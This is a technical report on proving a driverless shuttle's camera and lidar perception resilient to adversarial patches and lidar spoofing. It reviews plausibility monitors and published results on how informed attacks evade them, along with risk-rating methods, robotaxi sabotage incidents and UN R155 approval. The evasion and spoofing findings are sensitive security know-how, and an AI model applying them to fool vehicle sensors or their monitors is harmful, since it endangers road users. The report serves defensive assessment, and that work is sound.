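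The published monitors are far from that. Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% false alarm rate applies to each object in each scan, so a single real object in constant view would cause nearly 2,500 false alarms an hour. PercepGuard's 5% rate applies to whole tracks, so a shuttle that passed 200 objects an hour would get ten false alarms in that time. The detector in *AD²* raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at the simulation's 20 frames a second.

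A developer can require several consecutive alarms before the shuttle reacts. This removes isolated errors, but many errors persist from one scan to the next. Shadow-Catcher's false alarms typically occur when a larger object stands behind a smaller one and its points fall inside the smaller object's expected shadow. The larger object is still there in the next scan.

The other remedy is a more tolerant threshold, which lets an attacker shift the measured position further without raising an alarm. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the parked car's measured position jumps too far between frames, and ordinary errors in the jump are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. An attacker shifts the car's apparent position by 50 centimetres a frame, which adds up to 5 metres in a second.

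| False alarms allowed | Threshold | Chance of detecting the attack within a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 frames | 78 cm | 58% |
| 1 in 36 million frames | 111 cm | 1% |

Gradual attacks of this kind have worked in experiments. Hallyburton and colleagues attacked a tracker that accepted 99% of genuine measurements and rejected the rest as implausible, which at five measurements a second is already 180 wrong rejections an hour for each object. They moved a cluster of false lidar points a little at a time, and the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections in two seconds. It then predicted that a stationary car would hit the victim about a second later. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* concerns data shared between vehicles. One monitor in that study detected 14% to 73% of attacks that made larger changes, but only 5% to 13% of those that moved a car half a metre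 per frame. A different monitor remained effective against these small steps.

False alarms are easy to measure because they arise in ordinary traffic. The developer can run the monitor on shuttles in service without letting it affect the driving. If false alarms are independent, 3,000 hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Ten shuttles running ten hours a day would complete those hours in a month.

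### Attackers who know about the monitor

Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard with adaptive attacks designed to make a car look like a person and its bounding boxes move like a person's.

| What the attacker could alter | Detected, attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Detected, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch on the car | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| A patch large enough to cover the back of most cars | 100% | 85.7% |
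| More than half of the image | – | 42.4% |
| The large patch, with PercepGuard also using speed data | – | 99.4% |
| The same patch, plus the lidar and speed sensor | – | 72.7% |

The speed data help a great deal as long as the attacker cannot falsify them. The shuttle's attacker may not tamper with its speed sensor, so the fourth row is the most encouraging for the shuttle's developer. The road tests add little to this result because the team's 40-inch screen could show only the smallest patch size, which PercepGuard had already detected nearly every time in the digital tests.

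Other teams obtained weaker results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 in a test on 147 altered sequences, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacks that slightly shifted an object's boxes without changing its label. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports that PercepGuard's average detection rate for an attack on cameras that follow a chosen target was 2.8%, lower than its false-alarm rate on normal video. Man and colleagues designed PercepGuard to detect wrong labels, so the last two results are not failures at its intended task, though attackers can choose attacks it was not designed to detect.

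CARLO's designers also tried an informed attack, which aimed to shrink the false vehicle's box so that less empty space would show inside it. The attack failed, they explain, because their method moved all the false points together and could barely change the size of the box. Since the failure came from a limitation of the attack, it is only weak evidence that CARLO withstands informed attacks.

Hallyburton and colleagues then tested both lidar monitors against their frustum attack, which lines up false points with a real car. Few pulses appear to pass through the false object, so it looks physically plausible. Depending on the detection model, 92% to 100% of successful attacks got past CARLO and 58% to 91% got past Shadow-Catcher. The attacker needed no knowledge of either monitor. Shadow-Catcher also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, far more than in its original test. The researchers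 attribute the difference to the original team's use of hand-labelled boxes instead of a detector's output, and to settings tuned on the test data. No code was available for Shadow-Catcher, so they wrote their own version, and differences between the versions may also have contributed.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compared the output of an object detector with that of a second model that outlines each object. The average consistency score between the two outputs was 0.91 on normal images, but the score fell to 0.1 or less when an attack targeted one model. An attack designed to make both models wrong in the same way raised the score to 0.52.

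Chen and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image has a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen normal one. It was 99.9% for the best pairs of models under the simple attack and 95% under the informed one. They consider the defence effective because of these results, but a monitor can score 95% and still detect very few attacks at a threshold that allows one false alarm in 10,000 frames. Their 1,000 normal images were too few to measure a false-alarm rate that low.

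### After the alarm

The developer must show that the shuttle responds safely to an attack as well as detecting it. CARLO responds to a false object by deleting it. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this by placing false points behind a real car, so that pulses seemed to pass through the car and CARLO deleted it. With 200 points, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time against cars 50 metres away. A monitor like this could cause the collision that the resilience claim rules out. Man and colleagues recommend that a monitor warn the planning software about suspicious objects but never make it ignore them.

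The claim is easier to support if the shuttle stops when the monitor raises an alarm, but an attacker may want the shuttle to stop. When Hallyburton and colleagues created a false object in front of a vehicle running Apollo, the vehicle made an emergency stop in its lane. If the shuttle stops at every alarm, the attack is easier because a crude fake that the monitor rejects works as well as a convincing one.

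One intermediate response is for the shuttle to slow down and treat the suspicious object as real until it has better data. Yu, Li and colleagues designed a defence called PhySense that corrects wrong labels as well as detecting them. *AD²* suggests a safe halt or a backup controller but leaves both to future work. Its results also suggest that caution can hinder normal driving. Interfuser, a driving program with an added safety controller, generally performed better under attack than the other program in the study. With no attack, however, it completed only 74% of its route because it drove slowly, made needless stops and ran out of time.

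The response to an alarm has to be tested on the whole vehicle, starting with the time to detect. A monitor that needs five frames at ten frames a second adds 2.8 metres to the shuttle's 8-metre stopping distance, so the suspicious data must begin when the shuttle is at least 11 metres from the parked car. The developer should report the slowest alarms as well as the average, because the shuttle can still hit the car if the alarm comes too late.

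To test stopping behaviour, testers can trigger the monitor on the track and measure how hard the shuttle brakes, how far from the dummy car it stops and whether it blocks a junction. They should also trigger it repeatedly for an hour, for instance each time the shuttle moves off. The report should state how long the shuttle obstructed the road and who could restart it. It should also cover what happens if a remote operator starts dismissing the alarms, since an attacker could cause false alarms for a week before the real attack.

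### Monitors as evidence

A monitor can be much simpler to verify than the network it checks. The Shadow-Catcher prototype has about 1,200 lines of code, and an assessor can check the geometry in its first step by hand. This advantage is smaller for monitors that are themselves neural networks, such as the detector in *AD²*, which has 1.1 million parameters. A monitor that checks outputs instead of pixels also doesn't automatically need replacing when a new style of poster appears. Monitors leave a record too, and Hau and colleagues suggest using theirs for forensic analysis, which could reveal attempted attacks that did no harm and would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

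However, a monitor can fail together with the perception system it checks, because the two often share sensors and assumptions. Shadow-Catcher uses the same lidar points as the detector and takes its boxes from the detector. The two models that Chen and colleagues compared use the same camera image. PercepGuard depends on boxes that the attacker may already have altered, which is why its detection rate fell so far when the attacker could change half of the image.

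A more basic problem for the shuttle's developer is that Shadow-Catcher, CARLO and PercepGuard only check objects that the software has detected, while the claim is about a real car that it fails to detect. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that attacks that removed all of an object's lidar points succeeded every time despite CARLO. Man and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in PercepGuard.

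*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) reverses the shadow check by searching for shadows that have no detected object in front of them. This suits the shuttle's claim much better, because pulses that hit the parked car never reach the road behind it, so a gap should remain even if a spoofer erases the car's echoes. But gaps also appeared in the original Shadow-Catcher tests where the lidar had failed to measure the ground, and these could cause false alarms. An attacker might also fill the gap with false points. The developer would need to run removal attacks on the track, including some that try to fill the gap, and report how often the alarm came at least 11 metres from the car. The developer would then have to run the same version of the monitor, with the same threshold, on the shuttle's ordinary route to measure its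 false alarms per hour.

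## Risk ratings and records from vehicles in service

A developer may also argue that an attack is unlikely, even if it would work. Few people own a lidar spoofer, and fewer have a reason to use one on a business-park shuttle. Evidence that an attack is unlikely comes from risk ratings, in which analysts estimate how difficult each attack is, and from records of what people have done to driverless vehicles.

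### From damage to risk value

The usual method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Manufacturers also need a risk assessment for type approval under UN cybersecurity rules. For the shuttle, an analyst would go through these steps:

1. Damage scenario. The shuttle hits a parked car and injures its passengers. The analyst rates the impact from negligible to severe.
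2. Threat scenario. An attacker corrupts the perception system's output, so the parked car is missing from the list of objects.
3. Attack path. The attacker designs a patch, prints it, sticks it on the parked car and waits for the shuttle.
4. Feasibility. The analyst rates each path from very low to high. The easiest path normally sets the rating for the whole threat scenario.
5. Risk. Impact and feasibility together give a value from 1 to 5, and the developer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

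*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes how impact and feasibility combine into a risk value. For the most serious impact, the risk value is 5 if feasibility is high, 3 if it is low, and 2 if it is very low.

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out that two of them rate every path that needs physical access as very low, regardless of how well the vehicle resists attack. A poster never touches the shuttle, so analysts could disagree about whether an attack that uses one involves physical access. A team that decided it did would assign a risk value of 2 without examining the shuttle.

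### Scoring a patch and a spoofer

The other method, attack potential, adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table uses the standard's example points, but the judgements about the shuttle are invented.

| Factor | Patch, first attacker | Patch, after somebody publishes a design tool | Spoofer, first attacker | Spoofer, after somebody publishes plans |
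|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Several experts: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Confidential: 7 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 | Bespoke: 7 |
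| Total | 31 | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Very low | Medium |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

An attacker needs the shuttle's detection model to design the patch, and the developer keeps that model confidential. Once the patch is designed, the attacker needs only a printer and a few minutes beside a parked car. Someone building the spoofer can buy the same lidar the shuttle uses and study it at home, but has to stand at the roadside with the device as the shuttle approaches.

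The shuttle is the same in all four columns. Publication alone raises the patch's risk value from 2 to 5. If someone posted a finished patch that worked on the shuttle, the total would fall to 1. A spoofer sold ready-made might score 12, which also counts as high feasibility.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* reports a similar jump for an electromagnetic attack on a vehicle's start-up checks, which scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for someone following a published procedure. Smart card certifiers score the effort of inventing an attack and of repeating it separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't. Because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, the paper recommends rating attacks by the effort of repeating them, which is also the safer choice for the shuttle.

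The analyst also has to look for easier ways to cause the same damage. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes research from Munich in which the attacker places tape over a lidar or camera. The shuttle's resilience claim doesn't cover this attack, but a risk assessment of the whole vehicle has to include it. If tape could make the shuttle fail to detect a parked car, a very low rating for the spoofer would not reduce the risk of hitting it.

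### Two risk studies of perception attacks

Safety engineers assess accidental faults with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It rates how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2025) combines HARA with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in one workflow. It applies both to five weaknesses of camera-based neural networks, including poor robustness and outputs that make no physical sense.

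In one of their threat scenarios, which is close to the shuttle's, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They rated the impact high, the feasibility medium and the risk high. Running the two analyses side by side also showed that a weakness can matter more in one than in the other. For example, they judged implausible outputs, such as floating pedestrians, to have a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker can deliberately cause them.

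Each feasibility rating in the study is a single word with a short reason. The sticker gets "medium" because the attacker has to be physically close, yet in the shuttle example closeness accounts for only 1 of the patch's 31 points. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or an expert panel to check them.

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California report by Chakraborty and Chen (2024), tries to quantify the risk of physical attacks. It defines risk as the likelihood that somebody will use an attack in real life, so the scores exclude the harm the attack would do. Chakraborty and Chen surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023, sorted the attacks into eight types and listed seven factors that might influence an attacker's choice. They scored the attacks on three of those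 factors, which were ease of deployment, stealth and cost. Each factor got 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with 1 the most attractive to an attacker, and they multiplied the three scores.

Printed images of ordinary objects, such as a poster of a person, scored highest, at 1. Patches scored 0.67, stickers covering a whole object 0.44 and specially shaped objects 0.33. Electromagnetic interference scored 0.07, while projectors, lasers and sound each scored 0.04. Lasers scored low because the equipment can cost about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone in the street.

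The ranking of the attacks is believable, but the sizes of the gaps between their scores are not. A score of 1 cannot be a literal probability, and printed images score 27 times as high as lasers only because the scale runs from 1/3 to 1. Values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 would give the same order but a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, although equipment that is hard to deploy is often expensive too. The score leaves out four factors, including effectiveness, so an easy but useless attack could still rank first. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say a user study is needed to obtain real ones.

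### Would another analyst give the same score?

Small disagreements can change the result a lot. The points for time jump from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. If an analyst thought the first patch would take four weeks instead of five, its total would fall from 31 to 18 and its feasibility would go from very low to medium. If another analyst gave no points for knowledge because the resilience claim already grants the attacker the shuttle's design, the total would be 24 and the feasibility low. The published scales also differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists 10 points for up to six months, while *Automotive Hardware Attacks* lists 17.

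After their first months of applying the standard at a parts supplier, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* that one of its limitations is the difficulty of rating feasibility realistically and consistently. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, they singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts interpret very differently.

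Studies of other kinds of security rating suggest that agreement between raters depends on preparation. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3, agreeing exactly on 60% of them and to within one level on 96.7%. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system after practising on two examples, and their ratings matched the original severity band 92.5% of the time. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) found that individual rankings by 39 security experts varied, but pooling them gave more consistent results.

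The shuttle's developer could therefore have several people practise on shared examples, then score each attack separately, and keep the individual scores. If some give an attack 4 points for time and others give it 17, an assessor should be concerned by the disagreement, even if the average looks reassuring.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. Before Sato, Suzuki and colleagues spoofed a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, a panel of experts might well have agreed that the attack could not work at road speeds. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* suggests giving no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it. A developer who scores the patch at 17 points for time should be able to cite a test in which skilled people tried for more than a month.

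### What people have done to driverless vehicles

Documented interference mostly involves cheap objects. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that an activist group was disabling Waymo and Cruise vehicles by placing traffic cones on their hoods. In late 2026, a man in Denver trapped Waymo vehicles with cones and threw eggs at them. Waymo counted at least 30 episodes, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

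Other people have attacked the vehicles directly. 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* reported at least 21 attacks since 2017, including one by a man with a handgun. Fortune (2025) reported that people smashed robotaxis and set some on fire during protests in Los Angeles. According to Fortune (2026), a San Francisco prankster had 50 Waymos ordered to one street, without interfering with the vehicles' sensors.

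None of these incidents involved an adversarial patch or a lidar spoofer. The use of cones comes closest to blinding, but how it works is unclear. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, says in one place that the vehicles treat cones as no-go zones and in another that cones obstruct their cameras. If a vehicle stops because it has correctly detected a cone, its perception is working and a better detector would not help.

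### Attributing a crash to an attack

Crash records are weak evidence about perception attacks. Westword reported in August 2026 that Waymo's driverless vehicles had been in more than 1,600 collisions that led to police reports since 2020. If an adversarial patch had contributed to one of them, the report might not mention it. The summary of a January 2026 report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, about a Waymo vehicle's collision involving a traffic cone gives the speed, the city, the lack of injuries and whether automated driving was on. Those details don't show whether roadworkers left the cone or somebody placed it to cause trouble.

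An incident's outcome does not show its cause either. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes vehicles that drove past signs closing a ramp. This happened without an attack, but an attacker who altered the signs could have produced the same result. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) notes that people generally assume real incidents with vision systems are benign, and that forensic work on such attacks remains difficult.

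Companies also report only some of the incidents they know about, and they can't report attacks that nobody noticed. In Denver, Waymo's investigator took seven of the 30 or more episodes to the police, and prosecutors declined to file charges. Asked about the earlier attacks in Arizona, a spokesperson said, "We report incidents we deem to pose a danger", according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018*.

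For the shuttle's records to be useful, they would need to contain at least the following.

| What to log | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| Camera images and lidar echoes from before and after the event | Whether there was a strange pattern or an extra set of pulses |
| Each sensor's detections before fusion | Which sensor lost the car |
| Decisions by the tracker and monitors | Whether the software discarded a car it had detected |
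| Software and firmware versions | Which version to use when replaying the event |
| Place, time and light | Whether other shuttles had trouble at the same spot |
| Actions by remote operators | Whether somebody dismissed an alarm |

Shuttles should save this data after hard braking, near misses and disagreements between sensors, as well as after collisions. A lidar removal attack may cause none of these if the shuttle happens to pass the hidden car safely, so the developer should also look for cars that one shuttle detected much later than others did at the same place. Staff need instructions to photograph and keep suspicious objects, because a poster can be gone within the hour.

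### What few known attacks can tell a developer

Suppose people have made *N* attempts to cause a collision with a patch. Each succeeds with probability *s*, and investigators recognise a success as an attack with probability *r*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the records contain no such attack is

(1 − *sr*)ᴺ

If the patch works half the time and investigators recognise one in ten successful attacks, the chance that the records contain no recognised attack is 77% after five attempts and below 1% after 100. The developer doesn't know how many attempts there have been, and if there have been none, the records will be empty however dangerous the patch is.

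High mileage does not solve this problem. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo has driven more than 270 million driverless miles. If none of those miles included a collision caused by a patch, the rule of three would put the rate below about one per 90 million miles. That bound holds only if someone would have recognised such a collision. Like any average over past traffic, it also does not cover a capable attacker who has yet to try.

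*N* should also be small because anyone who wants to stop a robotaxi can use a cone and has little reason to build a spoofer. This might change if vehicles could handle misplaced cones, or if an attacker wanted to cause a crash rather than a nuisance.

Field records are much more useful for deciding what to work on first. The Denver episodes required no technical skill, yet they cost Waymo about $2,000 in cleaning and took vehicles out of service. A developer with a limited budget should test how the shuttle and its remote operators handle a cone before spending a month on rare lidar attacks. It should test posters next, because they are cheap and the claim covers them.

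The Denver case should also make analysts more careful about deterrence. Police had photographs and video of the man and knew which company owned his car, but they still had not identified him in early December. Chakraborty and Chen gave lasers a lower risk rating partly because passers-by would see the equipment, but the risk of being seen may deter fewer people than they assumed. A low rating can justify testing the spoofer later than the posters, provided the developer sets a date for the test and brings it forward if somebody publishes plans for the device or starts selling it.

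## Process evidence and product evidence in cybersecurity type approval

In Europe, Japan and several other markets, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle model. An authority grants approval after it or a testing organisation, called a technical service, has checked the model. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out the cybersecurity rules and requires two kinds of evidence. Process evidence is about how the manufacturer works, such as an audit of how its staff track new attacks. Product evidence is about the vehicle itself, such as a test in which somebody aims a spoofer at the shuttle's lidar. The regulation describes the manufacturer's procedures in far more detail than the tests, and it never mentions adversarial patches or lidar spoofing.

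### What the regulation requires

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which it manages the risk of attacks. These must cover development, production and the years after production ends when vehicles are still on the road. The manufacturer must show how it identifies and rates risks, tests its vehicles and checks whether existing defences still work against new threats. Once it has the certificate, it can apply for approval of a particular model.

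| Clause | What it requires | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 and 7.2 | An audit of the management system, leading to a certificate valid for up to three years | Process |
| 5.1.1 | Document checks on suppliers, risk assessment, test results, defences, attack detection and data logging | Mostly process, with product evidence in the test results |
| 7.3.3 | An "exhaustive risk assessment" of the model | Expert judgement about the product |
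| 7.3.6 | "Appropriate and sufficient testing" by the manufacturer before approval | Product |
| 5.1.2 | Tests of a vehicle by the authority or technical service, on a sample that focuses on high risks | Product |
| 7.4.1 | A report at least once a year on monitoring, new attacks and whether defences still work | Process, plus product evidence if the manufacturer retests |

Clause 7.3.6 requires the manufacturer to verify by testing that its defences are effective, whereas clause 5.1.2 only requires the authority to verify by testing that the manufacturer has "implemented the cyber security measures they have documented". For the shuttle, the authority could do this by triggering the plausibility monitor on a track and confirming that it raises an alarm. It would not have to test whether the monitor detects an attacker who knows how it works.

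The regulation doesn't set a number of tests, a skill level for testers or a required level of resistance. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was insufficient, but it has to decide for itself how much testing is sufficient. To limit differences between countries, each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database before it first grants an approval, and other authorities can comment.

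Sampling also makes the authority's tests depend partly on the manufacturer's ratings. In the earlier risk assessment of the shuttle, the patch had "very low" feasibility for the first attacker and "high" feasibility once somebody had published a design tool. A developer who used the first rating would probably keep the patch out of the sample, although the authority may test lower risks too if it thinks to do so.

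The yearly report could provide fresh product evidence, because the manufacturer has to confirm that its defences are still effective. The clause does not specify how to establish this, so while a careful developer would first test the shuttle against newly published attacks, a less careful one might rely on the absence of complaints.

### Does the regulation cover a poster?

Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, with a defence for each. Most concern networks, servers, software updates and stolen data. A few come close to describing attacks on perception.

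| Entry | Threat | Listed defence |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| 20.3 to 20.5 | Falsified monitoring, driving or diagnostic data, such as mileage | Access control, and possibly comparing data from different sources |
| 32.1 | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

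The literal wording of entry 16.3 covers lidar spoofing, but the entry belongs to a group of threats to the vehicle's external connections. Its listed defence would not stop a spoofer, because a lidar has to accept light from the street.

Using a magnet, as in entry 32.1, is a physical attack. Preventing unauthorised access may protect a gearbox, but it cannot stop somebody from sticking a poster on someone else's parked car.

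Comparing data from different sources is sensible advice for perception, and both sensor fusion and cross-sensor monitors do it. The annex lists this only as a measure that "could" help, and only against falsified vehicle data. The comparison would also fail against the frustum attack described earlier, which places false lidar points where they agree with the camera data.

Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". There is a good case that this includes patches and lidar spoofing. UNECE defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual. The annex describes its list as a baseline, and the first impact it mentions is an effect on the vehicle's safe operation. An authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive, and omitting a listed threat is only one way an assessment can be incomplete.

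A manufacturer could reply that the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that a poster does not threaten any component. On this view, the problem belongs to safety engineering because the camera records the poster accurately and the software misinterprets it. This argument is weaker for a spoofer, which sends false signals into the lidar.

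The gearbox example also undermines the argument when applied to posters. A sensor with a magnet beside it also measures its surroundings accurately, yet the regulation lists that attack. Patches and lidar spoofing are therefore better read as relevant risks for a vehicle that relies on cameras and lidar to drive itself.

Even so, a manufacturer can consider a risk and then dismiss it. Italy's Ministry of Infrastructure and Sustainable Mobility published guidelines for applying the regulation, titled *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). In them, the ministry accepts that even threats listed in Annex 5 may turn out to be "not relevant" or "negligible", and it expects manufacturers to consider all "probable" sources of risk. A developer might argue that adversarial patches are improbable because none of the documented incidents with driverless vehicles involved one.

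### The dispute over spoofing examples

A dispute about satellite navigation shows that it matters in practice whether Annex 5 names an attack. *UN R155* (2023), a proposal from the engineering society SAE International, concerned the annex's examples of spoofed messages. SAE's expert told a UN working party that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence against false navigation signals, but that the example should not be listed until the technology was in wide use. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union confirmed that nobody had deployed it yet.

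The UK's expert thought this was a misunderstanding, since the regulation does not require any particular technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said an example can become a requirement in practice and that this had already happened to one supplier. In June 2023, countries voted 35 to 0 for an amendment to the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The current text still gives satellite navigation messages as an example.

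The dispute suggests that if suppliers treat examples as requirements, they may also treat unlisted attacks as optional. These could include attacks on cameras and lidars, which the examples omit, although the dispute did not concern those sensors.

A UK proposal from April 2026 suggests the same. It would add threats to Annex 5 that arise when an attacker breaks into the computers of a company operating automated vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The UK would have less reason to propose this if it expected "any other relevant risk" to be enough. UNECE's *UN R155* (2026) lists the working party's current activities, which include vehicles built in several stages and the approval of separate components, but not perception attacks. The next amendment, due for a vote in March 2027, clarifies the regulation's scope.

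### What ISO/SAE 21434 adds

Manufacturers commonly prepare for approval with ISO/SAE 21434, the standard behind the risk ratings discussed earlier. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard. The standard sets requirements for procedures and the documents they must produce, but does not mandate specific technologies, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*.

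The main testing documents are an integration and verification report and a validation report. Verification checks that a defence meets its specification, while validation checks that it is adequate. Suppose the specification requires the shuttle's monitor to raise an alarm within five frames when camera and lidar disagree. An engineer can verify this by feeding in conflicting data and counting frames. A monitor that passes could still fail validation, which would include an attacker who makes the two sensors agree on something false.

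*A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity Validation* (Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard covers test methods only at a high level. The standard recommends functional testing, vulnerability scanning, penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds software large amounts of invalid or random data. The survey describes penetration testing as a recommendation in one place and a necessity in another. Either way, the manufacturer and its testers have to decide the details, such as whether to attack the cameras.

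Two further documents should fill in some of this. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 defines cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how rigorously a manufacturer must work towards each security goal. *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (2026) describes the current four-level scale. The draft described in GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reduces the levels to basic, intermediate and advanced. A higher level can require deeper, more formal and more independent work, so the developer might need outside testers for the goal of not hitting a parked car.

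The draft also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility rating a component should have once its defences are in place. This resembles a resilience claim, because testers can refute it by finding an easier attack than the target allows. However, it appears only in an informative annex.

ISO/SAE TR 8477 covers verification and validation. As a technical report, it will offer guidance, not requirements. Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (December 2025) reported that the working group was still preparing both documents for their draft ballots and expected to publish PAS 8475 in early 2026. The group missed that date, since DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists a draft of PAS 8475 from July. Krzeszewski (2025) describes the work on both documents as a precursor to a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434.

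Guidance on audits is further along. ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* is a draft second edition that will replace the 2022 guidelines.

### What an authority checks in practice

The Italian guidelines turn these general duties into a procedure. Auditing a manufacturer's management system takes up to 21 days. The ministry repeats the audit every three years and carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year in between. Approving a vehicle model takes up to 17 days, including at most two for repeating tests on the vehicle.

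For the vehicle, the assessors score each of eight requirements 2, 1 or 0. The model fails if any score is 0 or the average is below 1.7, and the repeated tests must also have a satisfactory result. A model can therefore pass with a score of 1 on two of the eight requirements, and one of those two could be the requirement on the manufacturer's testing.

As evidence of sufficient testing, the Italian ministry suggests that a manufacturer document the following:

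- what it tested, why, and what would count as success
- which methods it used, and how much effort went into them
- who did the testing, and their qualifications
- the results and the pass criteria.

This covers much of what an assessor needs from a penetration test report. Under the guidelines, testing procedures are also inadequate if the manufacturer takes a vendor's claims at face value, or if "assurance is assumed because there have been no known problems to date". The shuttle's developer therefore could not rely on having no recorded incidents.

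Two days is very little time to test perception attacks. At ten minutes a run, two eight-hour days allow 96 runs. If the technical service divided them equally among the eight attacks from the earlier track exercise, each attack would get 12 runs. If an attack failed in all 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Even 96 runs would be possible only if the testers spent no time on setup and tested no other part of the vehicle, including its radio links and update system.

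The Italian assessors choose which tests to repeat, paying particular attention to the threats in Annex 5. The cybersecurity expert needs an engineering or architecture degree, five years at a technical service and at least 40 hours of training on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434. None of the required qualifications concerns machine learning or lidar, although outside experts normally help with the tests.

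Authorities elsewhere have similar difficulties. Roberts and colleagues found no standard anywhere with detailed instructions for testing a whole vehicle's cybersecurity. They attributed this to the field's immaturity. Some Asian standards are more specific, but they cover single components such as gateways and charging systems. In Germany, a technical service carries out functional and penetration tests, supervised by a neutral party.

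Roberts and colleagues also surveyed manufacturers, suppliers and engineering companies. Only a third used a baseline set of tests for every product, and a third had not yet adopted the standard's verification and validation procedures. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, so these fractions may represent only a few companies. It lists commonly used tools, including network scanners and software analysis programs, but none designed to attack a camera or lidar. Academic researchers were already testing attacks on both, so approval practice lagged behind research.

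### The case for judging the process

A test result can become outdated as soon as attackers change their methods, as happened with the two lidars that had largely resisted the 2023 removal attack. A manufacturer with a good monitoring procedure would have read about the improved attack, repeated its tests and looked for a fix. The Italian guidelines mention conferences as a source of information about new risks.

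Audits also scale better, because one management system can cover every model a manufacturer makes, whereas a serious attack on perception takes weeks for each model and may need repeating after an update. An audit can also extend to suppliers, for example by checking whether the lidar maker has to report vulnerabilities in its firmware. The developer cannot train the shuttle's software to pass an audit, because an audit has no fixed set of attacked images.

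However, a sound process can produce a vulnerable model. Suppose the shuttle's developer assesses every listed threat, tests all the published posters, hires an outside team that fails to cause a collision in a month, and documents everything honestly. The developer gets full marks in the audit, but a poster that nobody thought of could still hide the parked car. The audit shows that the developer looked for such a poster competently, which makes its existence less likely but does not quantify the danger.

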